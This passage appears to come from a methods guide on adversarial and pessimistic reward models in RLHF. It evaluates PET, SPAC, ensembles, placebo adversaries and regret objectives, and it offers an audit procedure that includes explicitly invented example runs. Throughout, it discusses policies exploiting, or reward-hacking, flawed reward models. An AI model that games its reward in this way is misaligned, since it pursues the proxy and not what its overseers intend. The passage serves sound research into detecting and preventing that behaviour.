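The basic experiment has four runs, one for each combination of reward (adversarial or ordinary) and KL penalty (with or without). The table gives the average gold reward after full training for the three-response example. The gold rewards are 0.85 for a, 0 for b and −1.21 for c, and the reference policy is uniform. The middle row shows a halved ordinary reward, to represent an adversary that only shrinks rewards.

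| Reward | No KL penalty | KL penalty, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −1.21 | −0.26 |
| Ordinary, halved | −1.21 | −0.19 |
| Adversarial | 0.74 | 0.30 |

Removing the penalty raises the gold reward by 0.44 with the adversarial reward and lowers it by 0.95 with the ordinary one, so the interaction (the difference between these effects) is 1.39. Halving the ordinary reward gives an interaction of only −0.07, because without a penalty the policy still ends up always answering c.

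Xu and colleagues ran these four combinations with PET, using a 1-billion-parameter model that summarizes Reddit posts. The table gives the win rate against human summaries, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets. Before reinforcement learning, the model won 25.6 percent of comparisons.

| Reward | No KL penalty | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 40.8% (114.0) | 36.0% (11.6) |
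| Ordinary | 7.2% (192.6) | 40.2% (9.2) |

The pattern matches the example, with an interaction of 37.8 points. If the test used 500 prompts, the standard error from the choice of prompts is about 4 points, so sampling noise can't explain the interaction. The result is good evidence that closeness to the reference policy isn't the whole cause, because the pessimistic reward's policy moved about ten times as far without the penalty as with it, and its win rate was no worse.

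The smaller differences in the table are only weak evidence that PET and a KL penalty together are too pessimistic. With the penalty, the pessimistic reward's win rate was 4.2 points lower than the ordinary reward's, and removing the penalty raised the pessimistic reward's win rate by 4.8 points. Each difference has a standard error of about 3 points.

Xu and colleagues ran a second seed for only two of the four combinations. Across both seeds, the pessimistic reward without a penalty averaged 41.4 percent and the ordinary reward with a penalty averaged 40.5 percent. The 7.2 percent result, which accounts for most of the interaction, comes from a single run. Ordinary training without a penalty often collapses, so the direction of the result is believable, but its size could change a lot between seeds.

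### Comparing policies at equal KL

The two policies trained without a penalty ended at different distances from the reference policy. If the pessimistic reward had only slowed training, the policy trained on it could be at an earlier point on the same curve as the other policy, before the win rate fell.

A rough calculation suggests this is unlikely. The 2022 scaling study's formula for gold reward has two constants, which we can fit to the two ordinary runs by measuring gains from the starting win rate of 25.6 percent. At a KL divergence of 114, the fitted curve gives the ordinary reward a win rate of about 23 percent, or 17 percent if we fit log-odds instead. The pessimistic reward reached 40.8 percent at the same divergence. However, two single runs can't establish the shape of a curve, and the formula describes gold rewards rather than win rates. Saved checkpoints from the ordinary run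 would be much better evidence.

In a new experiment, the tester should save checkpoints often, choose several KL values in advance, and compare the two policies' gold rewards at each value on the same prompts. The final checkpoints are also worth comparing, because pessimism may reduce KL by steering the policy away from poorly covered responses, and a comparison at equal KL leaves out that part of the benefit.

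Best-of-n sampling makes a fair comparison easier. For a given n, both rewards rank the same number of samples, and both policies have the same upper limit on KL divergence from the sampling model. The scale of the rewards doesn't matter, because multiplying every reward by a positive constant leaves the chosen response unchanged. Xu and colleagues tested four values of n and fine-tuned PET separately for each.

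| Samples, n | Pessimistic reward | Ordinary reward | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 38.2% | 28.4% | 9.8 |
| 32 | 36.6% | 32.0% | 4.6 |
| 64 | 39.2% | 32.0% | 7.2 |
| 128 | 36.8% | 34.2% | 2.6 |

The pessimistic reward beat the ordinary reward at every n, so PET improved the ranking of responses. But the ordinary reward's win rate rose with n, so these tests show no overoptimization that pessimism could have prevented. If the benefit came from removing overestimates, it should also tend to grow with n, because a larger sample gives the policy more errors to exploit. The measured lead shrank instead, but each lead has a standard error of about 3 points, so the trend could be noise. These results fit a generally better reward model at least as well as a pessimistic one.

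### Matching scale, training and tuning

If the policy's training algorithm doesn't normalize rewards, the tester can multiply the ordinary reward by a constant so that its standard deviation over the reference policy's responses matches the adversarial reward's. PET's results already give some evidence that the adversarial reward isn't just a scaled-down version of the ordinary one. A smaller reward should keep the policy closer to the reference, as a heavier KL penalty would. But when both were trained with a KL penalty, the pessimistic reward's policy moved slightly further from the reference than the ordinary reward's policy, 11.6 against 9.2.

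The runs should have the same number of policy updates and the same number of sampled responses per update. As in the preference-loss check, the ordinary reward model should also get as many extra training steps as the adversary.

A fair test should also tune both methods with the same number of trials and score the chosen settings on prompts not used for tuning. Xu and colleagues list a single KL weight, 0.05, for their PPO runs. A sweep might have found a better setting for the ordinary reward, which depends on the KL penalty much more than the pessimistic reward does.

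Response length needs its own control. According to the abstract of a later version of the PET paper, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, the ordinary reward favored long responses, and PET removed most of this bias. A policy that pads its answers would then gain little from the PET reward. To test whether removing length bias explains PET's result, the tester can estimate how the ordinary reward changes with length, subtract that effect, and train a policy on the corrected reward without a KL penalty. If this policy does as well as the PET policy, correcting for length is enough to explain the result.

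An adversary that stays within a small reward set is also unlikely to change length bias much. Length differs in almost every pair, so the data determine its average effect precisely. With 100,000 comparisons, a 2-nat allowance lets the adversary change the reward for one standard deviation of length difference by only about 0.01. The adversary can change the reward more for responses longer than any in the data, so the tester should measure the bias separately within and outside the range of lengths in the data.

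### Placebo adversaries

A placebo adversary keeps the extra training and changes to the reward but removes the feature that is supposed to make them work.

One placebo trains the reward model to lower the scores of another policy's responses, and its effect depends heavily on which policy is chosen. In the example, an adversary trained against a policy that always answers *a* lowers the score of *a* to 0.41 and leaves the score of *c* at 1.10. The run's policy then always answers *c*, as it would without an adversary.

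A uniform policy is a poor placebo. With a 2-nat allowance, the adversary trained against it lowers the reward for a only to 0.77 but the reward for c to −1.17, because c has so few comparisons. A policy trained on that reward always answers a, which is nearly the pessimistic solution. Responses from the preference data make a safer placebo, because the comparisons constrain their rewards much more tightly.

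PET offers a simple version of both tests. At each step, it lowers the score of the best of 64 responses sampled at temperature 0.7, relative to a reference response sampled at temperature 0.1. Higher temperatures produce less probable wording, so this training could teach the reward model to penalize unusual text even if choosing the best response contributed nothing. The tester can replace the best of the 64 with a random one and leave everything else unchanged. If the resulting policy still wins about 40 percent of comparisons without a KL penalty, PET didn't need a policy that seeks high reward. Pessimism could still be the cause, since random samples may include responses that the preference data covers poorly. Repeating the run with responses from that data would help separate the two explanations.

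A second placebo gives the reward model random targets. The tester records how much the real adversary changed each response's reward, shuffles those changes among the responses, and trains a copy of the ordinary reward model to reproduce the shuffled changes. Each response must keep the same random change throughout the run, because fresh noise would average out.

These changes can't always match the real ones in both size and effect on the preference loss. At the example's solution, the adversary lowers the reward of a by 0.42 and that of c by 0.67. Swapping the two changes raises the preference loss by 4.8 nats instead of 2. The tester should run one version with the original sizes and another with every change scaled down until the loss matches. In the example, both versions leave c with the highest reward.

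The third placebo freezes the adversary early and continues to train the policy, to test whether the adversary has to keep responding. The result can depend on when the adversary is frozen. If it has just responded to a policy that always answers c, its frozen reward leads the policy to a, but freezing it one round later leads the policy back to c. The test therefore needs several freezing times. PET always freezes its reward before PPO, so a more useful test for PET would continue the adversary's training during PPO.

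### Changing the coverage

Pessimism should help most where preference data are sparse. Suppose b and c both have a true reward of 0, and a is known to have a reward of 0.85. Ordinary training will choose c over a if c happens to win more than 70 percent of its comparisons with b.

| Comparisons of c with b | Chance that ordinary training chooses c | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31% | 0.27 |
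| 20 | 2% | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.002% | Almost 0 |

The last column shows the most that pessimism could help in this case. If c were really better than a, pessimism could instead delay the policy's move to c, so an experiment needs some responses that are really better than a and some that are not.

The tester can check this prediction by deliberately removing data. For Reddit summaries, the tester could randomly divide the forums into two groups, delete 95 percent of one group's comparisons, and train an adversarial policy and an ordinary policy on what remains. The tester would then restore those comparisons, delete 95 percent of the other group's, and train both policies again. If pessimism causes the adversarial policy's lead over the ordinary one, the lead should be larger in whichever group has had its comparisons deleted.

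Deleting comparisons at random gives stronger evidence than sorting an existing dataset by coverage, because prompts with little data may also be harder or have noisier labels, and random deletion breaks that link. The amount by which the adversary can raise the summed loss, in nats, should stay fixed. If the run instead uses a fixed weight on the average loss, shrinking the dataset increases the penalty on each nat of summed loss. This weakens the adversary, so the experiment changes both coverage and adversary strength.

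A reward model may also generalize from the other forums to the thinned ones, in which case deleting comparisons hardly changes its uncertainty. The tester can check this by training several reward models on different samples of the data and measuring how much more their scores differ on the thinned forums.

### SPAC and forgetting

Ji and colleagues conjecture that pessimism kept SPAC from overfitting its training data and so reduced forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before SPAC training. The evidence comes from six benchmarks, including GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. SPAC's training data contained no mathematics problems, so a lower GSM8K score suggests forgetting.

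| Model | Six-benchmark average | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 60.1 | 39.7 |
| DPO | 62.0 | 36.0 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 62.7 | 39.0 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 60.6 | 34.9 |
| SPAC, round 1 | 63.1 | 38.7 |
| SPAC, round 3 | 64.5 | 40.9 |

SPAC retained more mathematical ability than DPO or SPIN, but the comparison with SPIN makes the conjecture less convincing. SPIN is close to SPAC with a data-fit weight of zero, which makes the adversary as strong as possible. If adversarial pressure alone prevented forgetting, SPIN should have forgotten least, yet its final GSM8K score was the lowest. The preference loss, which SPIN lacks, may explain SPAC's advantage.

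DPO, which uses the preference loss without an adversary, also did worse. This is consistent with a moderate amount of pessimism working best. But SPAC also trained in three rounds, with new responses and an updated reference model each time, while DPO trained for two epochs on the whole dataset. The missing control is DPO trained for three rounds on the same data splits, with the same updates to the reference model. Every model used a single random seed.

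Forgetting is also different from overoptimization. A model can lose mathematical skill while its answers to ordinary prompts improve, or exploit a reward model without losing that skill. The six benchmarks don't measure how much people prefer the answers, so they can't show whether SPAC prevented overoptimization.

### Reward models trained on altered text

Low drift and good results can also come from a reward model with no pessimistic objective. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* trains reward models on text with misspellings, swapped words and inserted sentences. When an altered response scores higher than the original, the training penalizes the difference. The training also makes small changes to the model's internal representation of each word and teaches the model to keep its preferences correct despite them.

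The study used these reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter policy at two KL coefficients. A language model then compared each trained policy with the original on 1,774 prompts.

| Reward model | Average judge score, coefficient 0.01 | Average judge score, coefficient 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +0.29 | +0.21 |
| Adversarially trained, medium strength | +0.34 | +0.32 |
| Adversarially trained, high strength | +0.34 | +0.32 |

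The lower drift of the policies trained on the adversarially trained reward models does not seem to explain their higher scores, even though the study compared policies at equal KL coefficients rather than equal KL. Doubling the KL coefficient lowered the score of the policy trained on the ordinary reward model, so merely holding that policy closer to the reference policy would probably have made it worse.

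Scale is also unlikely to explain the results, because the study normalized each reward model's scores using the original policy's responses. Better accuracy could explain the medium-strength result but probably not the high-strength one, because the high-strength model fitted held-out comparisons worse than the ordinary model did. Most likely, the training made the reward harder to exploit with superficial changes.

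Every run in these experiments used a KL penalty, so they can't show whether the reward model would prevent a collapse like the one in the PET experiments. They do show that low drift and a higher judge score together aren't enough to identify pessimism. A reward model trained this way would be a useful extra comparison for an adversarial run.

### Pessimism without a game

If pessimism is the cause, a fixed pessimistic reward should provide some of the same protection. Reward ensembles, which combine the scores of several trained reward models, give the cleanest test because the combining rule can be either neutral or pessimistic.

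Hahami and colleagues compare three rules from earlier work for combining an ensemble's scores: taking the average, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. The average is a good control for the other two because all three rules use the same models with the same training. If averaging already prevents overoptimization, the likely cause is reduced noise. If only the rules that give lower scores prevent it, that is strong evidence that pessimism is the cause. However, if the ensemble members share errors, even the lowest score will be too high. Hahami and colleagues also cite evidence that the lowest score can work worse than the average when the ensemble is small or its members are too similar.

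Their distributional reward model replaces a single score with a probability distribution over possible rewards. The pessimistic score is

−β · log E[exp(−r/β)]

where a smaller β makes the score more pessimistic. Suppose eight of ten models give a response a reward of 1 and the other two give it −1. The average is 0.6, and the pessimistic score is 0.18 at β = 1 and −0.84 at β = 0.1. Subtracting the variance divided by 2β, which is exact for a normal distribution, would give −2.6 at β = 0.1, lower than any model's score.

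In the three-response example, this variance formula ranks a above c for any β below about 2.6. A policy trained on the resulting reward without a KL penalty then always answers a. Its worst-case reward is 0.41, compared with 0.43 for the solution of the game, so a fixed penalty protects nearly as well here. For language models, the uncertainty is difficult to estimate. With five ensemble members, the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71 percent even if the rewards are normally distributed. Hahami and colleagues derive the formula but don't test it on a language model.

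*From Curiosity to Caution* tests a fixed penalty, using best-of-n sampling with up to 512 responses. Its method, called caution, lowers a response's score when a small network can't predict the reward model's internal features for that response. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at n = 512.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
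| Reward model and caution | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Caution alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

The caution-only control selects the most typical response and ignores the reward. It nearly matched the combined method on one benchmark and beat it on the other two, so the protection came mostly from avoiding unusual responses. A pessimistic estimate of the reward should outperform this control because it should also use the reward model's information. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model was so unreliable that ignoring it clearly improved results.

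The study also includes a control that is close to a placebo, in which the small network predicts a random network's features instead of the reward model's. On GSM8K, at the mixing weight that worked best, caution raised accuracy from 71.2 to 81.0 percent, and the random version raised it to 74.9 percent. More than a third of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the reward model's features. This control isn't a pure placebo, because a random network can still detect unusual text.

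### Two methods that worked for other reasons

Good results have previously misled researchers about why an adversarial method works. The Wasserstein GAN trains a network, the critic, to estimate the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of real and generated images. This is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Many researchers attributed the method's success to this distance. Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) tested that explanation in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*.

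In one experiment, a critic was trained for 300,000 steps on two fixed sets of 10,000 small photographs. Its estimates of the distance between the sets were about a tenth of the true value, 41.21. Estimation is harder in normal training because the generated images keep changing and the critic usually gets no more than ten steps between generator updates.

A more accurate estimate made the images worse. Another version of the method closely matched the distance between small batches of images but produced blurry faces. This was partly because of the distance measure used. On average, two batches of real faces were further apart than a batch of real faces and a batch of copies of the average face.

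Stanczuk and colleagues suggest two other reasons for the method's success. The original recipe limits how sharply the critic's output can change, and a similar limit also improved an ordinary GAN on a simple task. They also cite a large study that tested 100 random configurations of each kind of GAN and found that well-tuned ordinary GANs could perform about as well.

The same test applies to a reward game. The tester can bring the adversary closer to its best response while keeping the data-fit allowance fixed, then check whether the gold reward improves. If a better adversary consistently produces a worse policy, either the protection came from something else or the worst case is a poor target. The tester should also apply any limits on the adversarial run's reward model to the ordinary run.

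The second case comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from recorded data. Some methods train a simulator on the data, let the agent practice in it, and penalize the agent where the simulator is uncertain. The stated purpose of the penalty is to protect the agent from simulator errors. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned simulator with the true one. This removed the errors, so the penalties became zero and performance should have improved. Instead, the leading method's score fell by 84 to 96 percent on five of nine datasets.

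The cause was the short practice runs. The agent could reach some states only on the last step, so it never tried any actions from them. Training still used the estimated values of those states to update the values of earlier states, and nothing corrected the estimates when they were too high. The uncertainty penalties had helped by accident, because they tended to be larger near these states.

Sims and colleagues confirmed the cause in a small environment by correcting the values of only these states. This solved the problem completely, although it affected just 0.4 percent of the states in training. They also built a method that penalizes uncertain values directly, and it kept working with the true simulator.

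Both experiments have equivalents in a synthetic preference study, where the tester can score any response with the gold reward model. First, the tester trains an ordinary policy directly on the gold reward, with no adversary or KL penalty. If the policy's gold reward still collapses, the problem is in its training, and an adversary that prevents the collapse isn't doing so by removing reward errors.

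The second experiment starts from the ordinary learned reward and replaces only the scores of poorly covered responses with gold scores. A control run does the same for an equal number of well-covered responses. In the three-response example, correcting the score of c moves the policy from c to a and raises the policy's gold reward from −1.21 to 0.85, while correcting the score of a leaves the policy on c. If only the first correction prevents overoptimization in a language model, then errors on poorly covered responses cause the overoptimization, and the adversarial reward should lower the scores of those responses.

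## Turning the results into a diagnosis and a repair

A full audit can use more computation than the original run, because fresh adversaries and control runs both need training. The tester should start with the checks that need no training and stop at the first clear failure, since most of the later checks would need repeating after a repair anyway.

### The order of the checks

| Check | New computation | Stop if |
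|---|---|---|
| 1. Logged rewards and probabilities of fixed responses | None | The policy returns to earlier styles over several laps |
| 2. Preference loss on the training comparisons | One scoring pass for each reward | The rise is well above the allowance |
| 3. Policy's advantage under both rewards, and the last-layer worst case | Sampling and scoring | The last-layer calculation goes much lower than the adversary did at the same loss |
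| 4. Gold reward at saved checkpoints | Sampling and judging | The gold reward peaks and keeps falling |
| 5. Fresh adversaries against the final policy | Several reward-model training runs | Any of them lowers the policy's advantage by more than the accepted gap |
| 6. Search for better policies on the final reward | Sampling and short policy training runs | The two players' gains add up to more than the accepted gap |
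| 7. Control runs | Full training runs with several seeds | A placebo or matched ordinary run resists overoptimization equally well |

A failure in check 7 means that something other than pessimism may explain the good gold reward, a possibility that checks 5 and 6 can't rule out. The run may still have reached the pessimistic solution.

Once the tester uses check 4 to guide repairs, its gold reward is no longer a held-out measure, so the tester should keep one judge unused until the repairs are finished.

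### Four invented runs

The readings below are invented. All four runs were meant to solve the same hard-limit game with no KL penalty, using a data-fit weight to enforce the limit. The data contain 50,000 comparisons, the allowance is 40 nats and the accepted gap is 0.10. The reference policy is the baseline, and the gold reward is an advantage over it on the same scale as the learned rewards.

| Run | Rise in preference loss (nats) | Further reduction by a fresh adversary | Duality gap | Range of gold reward, last ten checkpoints | Final gold reward | KL divergence (nats) |
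|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 6 |
| 2 | 39 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 25 |
| 3 | 900 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 38 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 30 |

The further reduction is the final policy's advantage under the run's own adversary minus its advantage under the fresh adversary, which stays within 40 nats.

Run 1 has the best gold reward, but its adversary was idle. It used 0.5 of the 40 nats available, and a fresh adversary lowered the policy's advantage by another 1.10. The policy probably did well because it stayed close to the reference policy and training stopped before it reached many overestimated responses. Longer training would test that explanation. The idle-adversary diagnosis would be wrong if the 1.10 reduction nearly vanished on responses set aside for scoring.

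In run 2, cycling is a more likely explanation for the fresh adversary's gain of 0.70 than a weak adversary, because the run's own adversary used almost its whole allowance and the gold reward varied by 0.90 across checkpoints. The adversary was probably still responding to an earlier policy. If the tester then pairs the average policy with the average of the adversaries' scores and finds a gap of 0.08 and a gold reward of 0.60, the average policy is a good candidate even though the last checkpoint isn't. If the gold reward kept falling with the adversary frozen, that would suggest overoptimization instead of cycling.

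Run 3 shows why a small duality gap isn't enough. Its preference loss rose by 900 nats, so its adversarial reward is far outside the reward set. The gap therefore no longer limits how far the policy falls short of the pessimistic solution. If the tester replaces that reward with run 4's, which is inside the set, the gap rises to at least 0.5. The low KL divergence and near-zero gold reward both suggest that the policy has almost copied the baseline.

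The diagnosis is excessive pessimism, but held-out comparisons could show that this is wrong. If the adversarial reward fits them at least as well as the maximum-likelihood reward does, the policy may instead have trained too little. A worse fit doesn't by itself confirm the diagnosis, since the strongly trained reward model in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* had a worse fit but produced better policies.

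Run 4 is consistent with the pessimistic solution. The adversary used most of its allowance, neither player could gain much by switching, and the checkpoints were stable. The same searches found a gap of 1.15 in run 1, so they can detect a large gap. A single new adversary, perhaps from a different pretrained model, would overturn the diagnosis if it lowered the policy's advantage by 0.5 at the same preference loss. The high KL divergence is no reason to reject the run, nor would a low one be a reason to accept it, given the counterexample by Rashidinejad and Tian.

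### Matching the repair to the fault

| Fault | Repair | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Idle adversary | More or larger reward updates, then a lower data-fit weight if needed | Checks 1 to 6 |
| Cycling | A slower policy or optimistic updates | Checks 1 to 6 |
| Cycling | A KL penalty | The specification, then checks 1 to 6 with the penalty included in the gap |
| Cycling | Returning an average policy | Checks 4 to 6, on the exact policy to be deployed |
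| Excessive pessimism | A higher data-fit weight or tighter reward bounds | The specification if the bounds change, then checks 1 to 6 |
| Poor coverage | New comparisons | The maximum-likelihood reward and the allowance, then checks 1 to 6 |

Check 7 needs repeating whenever a repair changes something that the control runs have to match, such as the number of reward updates.

#### Strengthening the adversary

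The tester should first train a fresh adversary at the run's own data-fit weight. If this adversary lowers the policy's advantage much further, the original adversary needed better training and the weight isn't the problem. If it doesn't, the weight is probably too large.

For a fixed policy and a fully trained adversary, the rise in loss is roughly proportional to one over the square of the weight. This gives a first guess for the new weight:

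new weight = old weight × √(measured rise / allowance)

For run 1, this means dividing the weight by about nine. The guess is rough because the policy will respond to the stronger adversary. In the three-response example, the formula gives about 0.15 from a starting weight of 1, while the correct weight is 0.108.

#### Stopping a cycle

Updating the policy more slowly gives the adversary time to respond, which helps when the data-fit penalty gives the adversary a clear best response. A KL penalty may not be enough. Li and colleagues explain that in their safety game, standard updates generally have guarantees only for the average policy. The KL penalty makes the policy's side of the game strongly concave, but the other player's side is still linear, so nothing damps that player's movement. Optimistic updates are worth trying before a heavier penalty because they don't change the solution.

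Sometimes the cause is a detail of the loss. Cheng and colleagues trained two critics and found that if the policy maximized the lower of their scores, its loss could cycle between the critics when the data-fit weight was small. Training the policy on only one critic avoided this.

Their results also show how much the choice of checkpoint can matter. On one simulated-robot dataset, the final policy had a median score of 17.5, while the best of nine checkpoints had a median of 31.8. Part of the difference may come from choosing the highest score and from tuning the weight separately for each, but the gap is large enough to justify testing an average policy or a mixture of checkpoints.

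#### Reducing excessive pessimism

The formula for the new weight doesn't work for run 3, because the policy has already returned to the baseline. In the three-response example, weights of 0.001 and 0.01 both raise the loss by 8.0 nats. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting at a weight of zero, where training imitates the baseline, and raising the weight until performance drops. If their assumptions hold, none of the policies tried should be much worse than the baseline. This procedure uses a gold reward to choose the weight, so the final result needs to be evaluated with a different one.

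If changing the weight has no effect, the adversary may be lowering the rewards of responses that the data don't constrain. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which the adversary may choose any reward that has a given correlation with a proxy reward on the reference policy's behavior. The adversary can then make the reward arbitrarily low for behavior that the reference policy never produces. The repair in such a case is to bound the rewards or collect more data.

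#### Collecting comparisons

New comparisons are most useful on responses whose reward a fresh adversary can lower a lot while raising the preference loss only a little. In the three-response example, c has won three of four comparisons. If it kept winning at that rate, its lowest plausible reward would rise above a's after about 46 comparisons in total, and always answering c would then have a better guarantee than always answering a.

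Wang and colleagues argue in *The Flip Side of RLHF* that maximizing reward tends to expose overestimates, so the current policy's responses are a natural place to look for them. But a policy trained on an overly pessimistic reward avoids the good responses that its reward underestimates, so labels on its own responses won't correct those errors. The tester should also collect labels on responses from the reference policy and from an ordinary run.

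*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* gives a small example in a simulated garden, where three of the tomato squares started with a negative reward although the true reward for visiting them was positive. The paper's repair method eventually came close to the best performance, but it needed more preferences than when the starting reward erred only by being too optimistic.

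### Minimizing worst-case regret

Sometimes no data-fit weight works well, because the policy starts exploiting errors before it stops being too cautious. The objective itself may then be the problem, since worst-case reward ignores what a cautious policy misses. An alternative is to minimize worst-case regret. Regret is the best reward any policy could get minus the reward of the chosen policy, with both measured by the same reward model:

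min over π, max over r in R, of [max over π′ of E_π′[r] − E_π[r]]

Suppose one response has a reward of exactly 1 and another has a reward somewhere between 0 and 2. Always giving the first maximizes worst-case reward, but always giving either one could yield 1 unit less than the other would have. Giving each half the time limits this regret to 0.5. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* uses a similar example to show that maximizing worst-case reward and minimizing worst-case regret can lead to different policies. Regret also needs no baseline policy, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change it.

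*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) studies this objective as a response to overly conservative worst-case solutions. The 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues, whose benchmark appeared in the discussion of gold rewards, applies it to RLHF. Their adversary can change the rewards of a prompt's responses by a total of δ. Against a fixed policy π, its best move is to raise the reward of the response with the highest value of

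r̂(y) − δ · π(y)

This is a response that the policy seldom gives but that has a high learned reward. The training algorithm approximates the solution by adding a bonus to such responses and then applying GRPO.

With δ = 1, minimizing worst-case regret in the three-response example gives a policy that answers c 63 percent of the time and a 37 percent. This keeps more of the learned ranking than maximizing worst-case reward against the same adversary, which gives an even split. Wang and colleagues prove that the regret solution is at least as good whenever the learned reward ranks the responses correctly. If the ranking is wrong and c is really worth −1.21, the regret solution has a gold reward of −0.44, compared with −0.18 for the even split.

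#### The evidence

In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, where each policy trained for 300 updates, the best regret method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for ordinary GRPO and 0.79 for the worst-case method. The regret and worst-case methods differed in more than their objectives. The regret method's budget grew as the policy moved away from the reference policy, and it spread the bonus over several responses.

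A simpler version, which gave the whole bonus to one response, reached 1.17. This is well above 0.79, so changing the objective probably helped. But it is below GRPO's 1.27, so the advantage over ordinary training seems to depend on the additions. Tuning may also explain some of that advantage, since the paper describes a grid search only for the regret method.

The bonus may also work by keeping the policy's responses varied, since it favors responses that the policy seldom gives. The PPO and GRPO runs had no entropy bonus to encourage variety, so a GRPO run with one would be a useful control. When Wang and colleagues used a learned reward that agreed with the gold model on 95.2 percent of pairs, the methods' results were much more similar.

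#### What changes with a preference-fit reward set

If the adversary also has to fit the comparisons, as in the 2-nat set from the three-response example, minimizing worst-case regret gives a policy that chooses response a 45 percent of the time and response c 55 percent of the time.

| Policy | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 95% a, 5% c | 0.43 | 2.46 |
| 45% a, 55% c | −0.31 | 1.16 |

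Regret penalizes missing an excellent response as heavily as giving a terrible one. It is a reasonable remedy when missed improvements matter a lot, but a poor one when the main concern is avoiding bad answers. Switching to regret also changes the specification, so a fresh adversary must look for both a reward and a rival policy, and the lower-bound test no longer applies.

### Wording the result

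| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| The gold reward didn't fall during the run | "Did not overoptimize on this test, up to a KL divergence of 30" |
| Over several seeds, it did fall in ordinary runs with matched settings | "Resisted overoptimization better than ordinary training in this setting" |
| Placebos and controls for scale, KL and extra training didn't reproduce the benefit | "Pessimism is the likely cause of the improvement" |
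| Several strong fresh adversaries found little further reduction | "No adversary we trained lowered the policy's advantage below 0.49 within 40 nats" |
| Policy searches also found little gain, and the same methods found a large gap in a run known to have one | "Consistent with the pessimistic solution for this reward class" |

The numbers in the table come from run 4. They support the first, fourth and fifth statements, but without control runs they don't show that pessimism caused the good gold reward. For run 2, any claim about the solution should specify the average policy, because the last checkpoint has a large gap. "Consistent with" is better wording than "reached" because a stronger search could still find an improvement.

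The reward class determines what pessimism means, so it belongs in any claim that training reached the pessimistic solution. In the study of correlated proxies by Liu and colleagues, the worst case reduces to the proxy reward minus a penalty based on chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. The penalty has 0.75 times the weight of the proxy reward at a correlation of 0.8, and 2.3 times at 0.4. The pessimistic solution for that reward class therefore trades reward against distance from the reference policy.

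Xu and colleagues write in the abstract of the PET paper that "reward hacking can be prevented" without regularization. Their experiments support only the narrower claim that, on one summarization task, PET avoided the collapse seen when they trained on the ordinary reward without a KL penalty. They don't report testing against a fresh adversary or measuring a duality gap, so calling the result "consistent with the pessimistic solution" would go beyond their evidence.
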